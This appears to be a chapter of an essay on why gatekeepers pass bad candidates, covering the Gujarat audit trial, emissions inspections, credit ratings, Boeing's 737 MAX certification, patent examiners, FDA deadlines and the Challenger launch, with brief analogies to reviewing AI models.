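*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordinary audit system, which Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. Each plant in the trial's category had to hire and pay a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and reported the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine or close a plant that exceeded the limits. The board was the gatekeeper, but a falsely low reading gave it no reason to act, so a plant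 that exceeded the limits would in effect pass.

The court had included some safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The board hardly reviewed the reports because it thought they were too unreliable to use.

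The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the audit reported. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

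Near the end of the trial, the engineers made the same unannounced checks at some of the plants under the old system. For dust in boiler fumes, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. The auditors must have invented many of their readings, because if plants had controlled their dust just well enough to comply, the engineers' readings would also have bunched just below the limit. The auditors probably chose numbers just under the limit because very low readings from a dirty plant would have looked suspicious.

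The table gives the approximate results for all pollutants, as the researchers' estimates imply them.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess of passes in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |
| Excess as a share of readings that were really over the limit | 65% | 14% |

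The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

Better auditors might have joined the new system, but this can't explain most of the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. (When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with the repeat checks, the difference was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance.)

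About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

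The board's penalties explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. The dirtiest plants were the only ones with much to fear from an honest report, and the only ones that cut their pollution. More accurate assessment improves candidates' behaviour only to the extent that they expect to be refused if they fail.

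### Which of the changes mattered

The trial can't show which part of the new system had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced the parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. A plant can bribe an auditor assigned by the regulator if the regulator never checks the auditor's work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors. And an auditor has a reason to skip samples if his fee doesn't cover their cost, whoever assigned him.

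The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under this system declined through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in 2010. The researchers did not randomise this step, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently had a repeat check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which tentatively suggests that checks help even when the plant chooses the auditor. Higher income alone didn't make auditors honest, since a firm that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing.

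The evidence supports the package as a whole, not any one part of it. A regulator that only moved the fees into a central pool, as some might propose for reviewers of AI models, could not count on the same results.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the repeat checks might have started to collude with the auditors, and the engineers would then have needed checking too.

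### Drivers who choose their inspector

A motorist can also choose a lenient inspector. New York licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Garages can't compete on price, so they have a reason to attract customers with an easier test, especially since a loyal customer may spend far more on repairs than on the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

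A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 found an average pass rate of 93%. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in its pass rate, or about 1% fewer failures.

Two comparisons make leniency a better explanation than car condition for the higher pass rates in areas with many garages. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at organisations such as police departments and universities, which test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. The effect also appeared only among cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but some of the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed older cars two incomplete checks and newer cars only one.

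Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports readings similar to those in Gujarat, with a sudden drop in the number of emissions results at the legal limit. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) analyzed over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new company entered an area, a car's chance of passing at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the emissions failure rate by about half. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing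 companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

The increase was largest where only one company had previously served the area, and competitors after the first added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers could already go elsewhere. If most of the leniency appeared when a garage gained its first rival, a study that compares garages with three and four rivals will miss it.

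Drivers in Chile paid for their inspections whether or not there was a competitor, but the extra leniency appeared when they could go to one. Payment by the candidate was therefore not enough to produce it. This suggests that who chooses the gatekeeper matters more than who pays her.

Barahona and colleagues recommend having one company do all the vehicle inspections in each area, chosen by competitive tender, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and charge for switching. The researchers found no sign that competition improved service, except that inspections took 26% less time, which may only mean that inspectors checked less.

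They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. This supports the view that the extra passes were false, but I would not attribute the whole rise to them, because the government usually added competitors where the number of cars was growing. Traffic accidents did not increase, so there is weaker evidence that lenient safety checks did harm.

### Shopping for credit ratings

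A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and many investors are allowed to buy only bonds with a high enough rating. The company or bank that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged thousands of mortgages and other loans into complex securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating.

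Shopping of this kind inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security doesn't deserve the top rating, and each of three agencies has an independent 20% chance of giving it one by mistake. The security would get the top rating 20% of the time if the bank had to use an agency picked at random, but 49% of the time if the bank could see all three opinions and publish only the best. Agencies that want the bank's business also have a reason to give undeserved top ratings more often.

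Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest business interests influenced some credit rating agencies' ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged packaged loans more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond-rating market, much as pass rates rose in Chile.

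In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that they would be paid upfront, so an agency can give a bad opinion without losing the fee for that work. But unlike the reform tested in the Gujarat trial, the agreement lets the issuer keep choosing which agency to approach, so a bad opinion can still lose the agency future business.

### Why a monopoly may reveal only a pass

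The evidence from Chile suggests that a monopoly inspector is more honest than competing ones. But a monopoly that makes its money from certificates may prefer to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that, in a class of markets, such a monopoly earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

For example, suppose 150 sellers each have one product, and only the seller knows its value. The values are spread evenly from −£50 (a product that would do £50 of harm) to £100. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

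If the certifier publishes the exact value of each product it tests, only sellers whose products are worth more than the fee will pay it. The most profitable fee is £50. Fifty sellers have products worth more than that, so the certifier earns £2,500. The uncertified products are worth nothing on average, so buyers won't pay for them.

Suppose the certifier instead passes every product worth at least £0 and reveals nothing else. The average certified product is worth £50, so buyers will pay £50 for any of them. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is harmful and pay nothing for it. All 100 sellers with useful products will therefore pay a fee of up to £50, and the certifier can earn £5,000, the whole value of the certified products. The other 50 sellers know they would fail and don't apply, so this certifier never refuses anyone.

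The bare pass works because it lets a £5 product sell for the same price as a £95 one. The owner of the £95 product would like buyers to know its value, but selling it with an uninformative certificate is no worse than selling it without one. Buyers aren't harmed, since on average they get what they pay for. In this example, a greater number of useful products reach the market than under exact reporting.

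The theorem assumes that sellers can't change the quality of their products. If they can, the bare pass removes their reason to improve it, since a seller who raises a product's value from £20 to £90 still receives £50. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) argues that a certifier then has to reveal more to give producers a reason to invest in quality. Albano and Lizzeri, in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier would then give buyers noisy signals about quality.

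Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This seems to contradict the results from Chile, but the two cases differ in who uses the certificate. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers stick to their announced rules, and buyers pay less for products with uninformative certificates. In Chile, a driver only needs a pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in where the driver gets the car tested. Competition therefore improves certification when the people who rely on it can reward accuracy, but may otherwise encourage leniency.

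Pass-or-fail certificates are common, but this doesn't prove that Lizzeri's mechanism produced them. *Coarse Grades* points out that America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a similar result when sellers choose the test. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than the sellers would, so a test that reports only a pass isn't necessarily easy.

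### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The candidate can also employ the gatekeeper's staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing has a unit for this under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The unit's members are on Boeing's payroll but carry out oversight for the FAA (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

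The 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967, became the best-known test of this arrangement. Its engines were larger than those of earlier models and tended to raise the nose in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. According to the inspector general's report quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, without any action by the pilot.

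Between 2012 and 2014, the FAA and Boeing decided which parts of the 737 MAX certification the agency would supervise directly and which it would delegate. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the previous model's speed trim system, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020).

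Meanwhile, Boeing had significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose under certain conditions, but did not submit certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The software was also vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

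On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed the MCAS software in detail only after the crash, and some saw for the first time how it worked as a whole. Boeing was redesigning the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March and killed another 157 people.

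Investigators emphasized different causes. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA's parent department, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It blamed weaknesses in that process, including poor guidance on adding new technology to an existing model, for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

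It is hard to tell how much delegation contributed to the failure. If the FAA had kept the final approval, its engineers would still have had incomplete documents that described MCAS as a change to an old system. They might have asked more questions than Boeing's employees did, but they hadn't asked enough by the time they delegated the approval. Delegation probably made the error harder to catch, but the missing information had already made it likely.

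### Pressure on Boeing's authorised representatives

A Boeing engineer who refuses to approve a design on the FAA's behalf may delay a project that her managers want to finish. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, about one in three respondents reported "potential undue pressure" from managers over safety approvals. Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the survey covered a range of airliners and did not focus on the 737 MAX. An individual gave Congress the results outside Boeing's formal document production.

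Later surveys found similar problems. In a 2019 Boeing survey, 44% of the safety engineers who took part reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation for speaking up (The Spokesman-Review). In the FAA's own survey in 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees who took part raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). By 2022, in a survey that Boeing commissioned, the share concerned about retaliation had dropped to 24% (Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*). Nearly half of the engineers said that interference had eased, but 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had worsened.

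These surveys measure what employees felt but don't show how many designs they approved against their own judgement. However, the FAA found specific violations. It proposed a $1.07 million penalty because members of two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also accused Boeing of putting undue pressure on unit members or interfering with their work in 2018 and 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

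A Boeing engineer who refuses an approval risks a dispute, as does a hospital supervisor who fails a trainee (see the previous section), but the engineer's dispute is with the people who decide her pay and promotion. Ian Won, who then ran the FAA's office overseeing Boeing, wrote in 2021 that the company's structure strongly influenced how unit members were "appointed, managed, and allowed to perform authorized functions".

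### The 2020 law and the defence of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* explains that the Act barred the FAA from delegating the review and approval of key safety design features but still allowed delegation for less critical ones. The FAA must now authorise each member of an ODA unit itself and appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the Act made it illegal to unduly pressure unit members or give them conflicting work.

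The act also removed the FAA's duty to "delegate fully" the functions in a manufacturer's approved manual, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. Congress had imposed that duty in October 2018, which shows how widely lawmakers had accepted the case for delegation. The first crash happened that same month, so the duty can't explain the earlier decisions about MCAS.

That case rests on expertise. The people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually those who designed it. To check every part of an airliner itself, the agency would have to hire many specialists, pay them enough to stay, and keep their knowledge up to date even though they would not be building aircraft. Approving safer designs might then take much longer. AI companies that review their own models can make the same argument.

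I think this is a good reason to let the manufacturer run the tests and explain the results, but a weaker reason to let its employees make the final decision. Boeing also failed to get its expertise to the people who needed it. The House committee found that the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

A manufacturer can still influence the decision after the regulator takes it back. When the FAA recertified the aircraft in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. Yet the Senate Commerce Committee's investigators reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An independent gatekeeper that depends on the candidate for equipment, data or advice can still reach the answer the candidate wants.

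The law has not settled employees' worries either. It required an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel's report, published by the FAA, described a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Some unit members doubted that the company's reporting system would protect them from retaliation. The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleged that managers had retaliated against two of its members who, as FAA representatives, had insisted that Boeing re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787. One of them had left the company.

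The Gujarat trial suggests a way to use the manufacturer's expertise without relying entirely on its employees' independence. The FAA could repeat a random sample of delegated approvals, including some that the manufacturer had described as minor, and tell the company beforehand only that checks would happen. The sample could be small, since the engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings. Aircraft approvals are harder to repeat than pollution measurements, because two competent engineers can disagree about whether a design is safe. The checks would therefore work best on narrower questions, such as whether the documents describe the software that Boeing installed.

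## Deadlines, workload and the burden of proof

A gatekeeper with no stake in the decision can still pass bad candidates if she runs out of time. Whether she passes a candidate she hasn't finished assessing depends on which decision she has to justify. If she must give reasons for a refusal but not for an approval, she will pass every candidate whose faults she had no time to find. American patent examiners work under such a rule, and researchers have used changes in the examiners' workload to measure its effect.

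### Less time for each patent application

American patent examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application. The patent office sets a target number of hours, which is higher for complicated inventions and lower for senior examiners. Each promotion cuts the target by 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to test whether lack of time makes examiners more lenient.

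Frakes and Wasserman's data cover about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and resolved by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after her promotions, because lenient people may be more likely to stay in the job, which would make a simple comparison of senior and junior examiners misleading. Supervisors assign most applications at random within small technical groups, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better ones.

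The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields. The last column separates the effect of promotion from that of years in the job.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per application in AI | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after allowing for experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
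| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, signs some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Promotion also brings higher pay and, at the top two steps, authority for examiners to sign some or all of their own decisions. Less supervision doesn't explain the whole pattern, because grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't bring that authority. Higher pay doesn't explain it either, because examiners also get raises while they stay in a grade, and their grant rates eventually fell during those years. At GS-14, the rate jumped on promotion, then dropped by more than five points by the ninth year. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until another promotion cuts the time they have to write them.

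The rejections that became rarer were the slower ones to prepare, which also suggests that lack of time was the cause. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Between the lowest and highest grades, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by five percentage points, while the quicker kinds of rejection only levelled out. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at the lower grades too, but it's hard to see why that would affect obviousness rejections most.

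To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44% of these inventions. Patents from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than patents from GS-7 examiners.

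The extra patents are probably much weaker than this gap suggests, because they are only a small part of what a senior examiner grants. Suppose an examiner grants 54 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 73 at GS-14, and that both foreign offices would allow 50% of the patents granted at GS-7 and 43% of those granted at GS-14. About 27 of the GS-7 patents and 31 of the GS-14 patents would then succeed abroad, so the 19 extra patents would add only about four successes. These numbers roughly match the study's results, but they assume that inventions with foreign applications are typical of the rest. A foreign refusal also doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid.

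### Why an unfinished review becomes a patent

A hurried examiner could miss a fault in one patent application and wrongly reject another. American patent law shifts the errors toward wrongful grants, because it presumes that an application meets the requirements. An examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting it has to grant the patent.

Suppose an examiner suspects an invention is obvious but needs 20 hours to find the documents that would prove it. She rejects the application if she has 30 hours, but if she has only 15, she must grant the patent despite her suspicion. A notice of allowance also takes the least time to write, because it requires essentially no justification.

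She could send a vague rejection instead. Frakes and Wasserman doubt that many examiners do this under time pressure, since even a weak rejection takes longer than an allowance. The applicant can also answer a vague rejection easily, which returns the case to the examiner, much as repeat applications do. An appeal or internal review may then expose the poor work. One junior examiner told consultants hired by the office that, rather than doing what seemed right, "I'm essentially fighting for my life."

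The study implies that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year, and that its grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7. The office would then have to hire more examiners or let applications wait longer, which harms inventors with good applications. Frakes and Wasserman make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the savings on lawsuits would exceed the extra wages. Their evidence that a shortage of time raises the grant rate is strong, but they don't claim to have shown that the office grants too many patents overall, since other pressures might make it too strict.

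### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA also has deadlines, but a company has to show that its drug works. A reviewer with unanswered questions can therefore meet the deadline without approving the drug, by sending the application back.

The deadlines date from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to review 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline became ten months. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

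Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They then published a correction that changed their estimates, and FDA officials disputed the findings. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, covers a longer period and is a better guide to the size of the claimed effect.

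It first shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and 12 times as high as in the eighth. Before the law, there was no similar peak in the sixth month. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first deadline and moved to the tenth when the deadline did. It is very unlikely that something else caused both peaks.

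Carpenter and colleagues then compared the later records of 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) were 3.3 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors give ranges of about 1.5 to 32 times the odds for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 times for warnings.

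Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the pattern. When they cleaned the data and included some of these differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also written a reply to the 2008 paper.

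This dispute doesn't cast doubt on the bunching of approvals, but the safety effect remains unproven. Because the estimate is so imprecise, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change it a lot, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the deadlines are harmless.

A later study supports the idea that haste does harm, even when no law sets the deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* reports that drug approvals worldwide surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The researchers attribute both patterns to regulators rushing to finish pending work. In a summary published by the Cato Institute (2021), a think tank, they propose spreading approvals more evenly, or holding back some of the drugs approved in busy periods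 for a second review.

If haste causes harm, the drugs involved may still have deserved approval. A drug can do more good than harm and still injure patients because its label lacked a warning their doctors needed. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines limited their consultations with outside advisers and led to a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. But they found only weak evidence that drugs approved at the last moment missed this step more often than others.

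### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA also normally required its contractors to show that a flight was safe. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, the burden of proof moved to the engineers who wanted to wait.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found that a large amount of gas had blown past the primary seals. The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on that flight, and the engineers expected them to be at about 29°F (−2°C) for the Challenger launch.

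When Thiokol's teleconference with NASA began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, its engineers had had less than an hour to prepare their charts. They argued that cold would harden the O-rings and slow their movement, perhaps too much for them to seal in time, and recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He said he couldn't, because he had already presented all his data and had been trying to get more since October.

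Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president in charge of the booster programme, then advised against launching. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch over the contractor's objection. His colleague Larry Mulloy called the data inconclusive. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, that Thiokol had proposed a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said a 53°F limit might have kept the shuttle from flying until April.

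Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, and the break lasted about half an hour. According to Boisjoly, the general manager, Jerry Mason, began by saying, "We have to make a management decision." Boisjoly and a colleague tried again to explain the danger but gave up when nobody responded. Mason told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior executives then voted without the engineers.

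At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger took off the next morning and exploded 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol's managers had no new test results when they changed their minds. In their signed recommendation, they conceded that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the January 1985 flight, that harder rings would take longer to seat and that more gas might get past them. Boisjoly argues that under NASA's own rules, inconclusive data should have been enough to stop the launch. Instead, NASA put the burden on Thiokol to prove that flying was unsafe.

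The engineers' evidence was thin. Four test motors had fired with O-rings at 47°F to 52°F and shown no leak past the seals, though workers had first repaired holes in the putty that protected the joints. Two small-scale tests at 30°F had also shown no leak, but they used a solid block that couldn't flex as a real joint did. The engineers could not have proved from this evidence that the joint would fail at 29°F, but they argued for waiting because no one could prove that it would hold.

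Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy testified that everyone had been free to speak. Boisjoly's account of the managers' motives may be biased, because he had lost the argument and then watched the explosion. But the NASA witnesses agreed with him that Thiokol first advised against the launch and then, after the break, recommended it on data it still called inconclusive.

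The objection also never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. Late that evening, Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, a more senior shuttle official, that rough seas might delay the recovery of the boosters, but he didn't mention the dispute about the O-rings. He explained to the Rogers Commission that the launch had violated no rule and so had needed no waiver. Because NASA's launch rules didn't cover the temperature of the joints, senior officials gave less attention to the danger Thiokol's engineers had warned about than to the risk of losing some of the boosters' parachutes.

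### How damage became acceptable

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, whereas Boisjoly blamed them for giving in to a customer. She asked how experienced people had come to see damaged seals as acceptable.

The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. When damage appeared again, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted, and when it was worse, they analysed it and widened the range they accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 NASA had approved the joint many times, and in its engineering culture anyone who wanted to reverse that judgement was expected to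 provide numbers.

Thiokol's final recommendation, for example, argued that the seals could withstand three times the erosion found after the January 1985 flight. It treated damage that should not have occurred as a measure of how much more the joint could take. Boisjoly objected that the engineers were worried less about erosion that night than about whether the O-rings would seal at all.

The record of successful flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had about a 38% chance of surviving 24 in a row. None of those launches had tested the joints close to 29°F.

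Britain's Royal Air Force put similar trust in the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft it had flown for more than 30 years. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after so many years of flying. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

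A safety case is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe. If its writers start by assuming the system is safe, they will look for evidence to support that, and an unresolved hazard will seem like missing paperwork instead of a reason to stop flying. The Nimrod was also already in service, so the RAF would have had to ground it to act on doubts about its safety. A new design can gain a similar advantage if its maker presents it as a small change to an approved one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

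### When the default decides

The default is the decision that takes effect when a gatekeeper can't establish whether a candidate is good or bad. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates are good and 30 are bad. In the time she has, a gatekeeper can correctly settle 60% of each kind, and she learns nothing about the rest. If her workload doubles, she can settle only 30%.

| Default | Cases she can settle | Refusals | False passes | False refusals |
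|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Approve | 30% | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Refuse | 60% | 58 | 0 | 28 |
| Refuse | 30% | 79 | 0 | 49 |

The candidates and the gatekeeper's skill are the same in every row. When approval is the default, the extra work halves her refusal rate, and an outsider might conclude that the candidates had improved. When refusal is the default, the extra work makes her appear much stricter. A low refusal rate at a gate that approves by default may mean only that the assessors couldn't finish. Reviews of AI models could have the same problem if outside testers had too little time with a model and the developer treated an absence of findings as a pass.

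As with single decisions, the better default depends on the harm from each kind of error. In the 60% case, the gatekeeper knows nothing about 28 good candidates and 12 bad ones. She should therefore refuse by default if a false pass does more than about 2.3 times the harm of a false refusal.

Approval by default is therefore easier to defend for patents than for rocket launches. Most patents never reach a court, and a judge can cancel a bad one that does, though only after an expensive lawsuit. For Challenger, a refusal would have meant waiting for warmer weather, and even a delay until April would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew. If that loss was 1,000 times as bad as the delay, NASA should have waited unless it could show that the risk was below about 0.1%.

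The default also affects how much evidence the gatekeeper receives. If she has to prove a fault, a candidate may benefit from submitting a vague application or skipping a test that could go badly. If the candidate has to prove that it is safe, those gaps count against it, and it can often fill them more easily than she can. She still needs time to check its evidence, because the candidate will prefer tests that it expects to pass.

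Refusing by default has a weakness too, because it lets a busy or timid gatekeeper turn down good candidates without doing any work. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, a refusal just before a deadline often returns the work to the drug company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation than an approval. A gatekeeper who had to name the missing evidence could not refuse so easily, but naming it would take her far less time than proving that the candidate was dangerous.

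NASA's experience suggests that a general duty to prove safety is not enough. Under pressure, managers can argue about what counts as proof, and the people with doubts may lack the data to answer them. A written rule against launching with the joints colder than on any previous successful flight would have settled the question in advance. Mulloy would then have needed a waiver, which the people requesting it would have had to justify.

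## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

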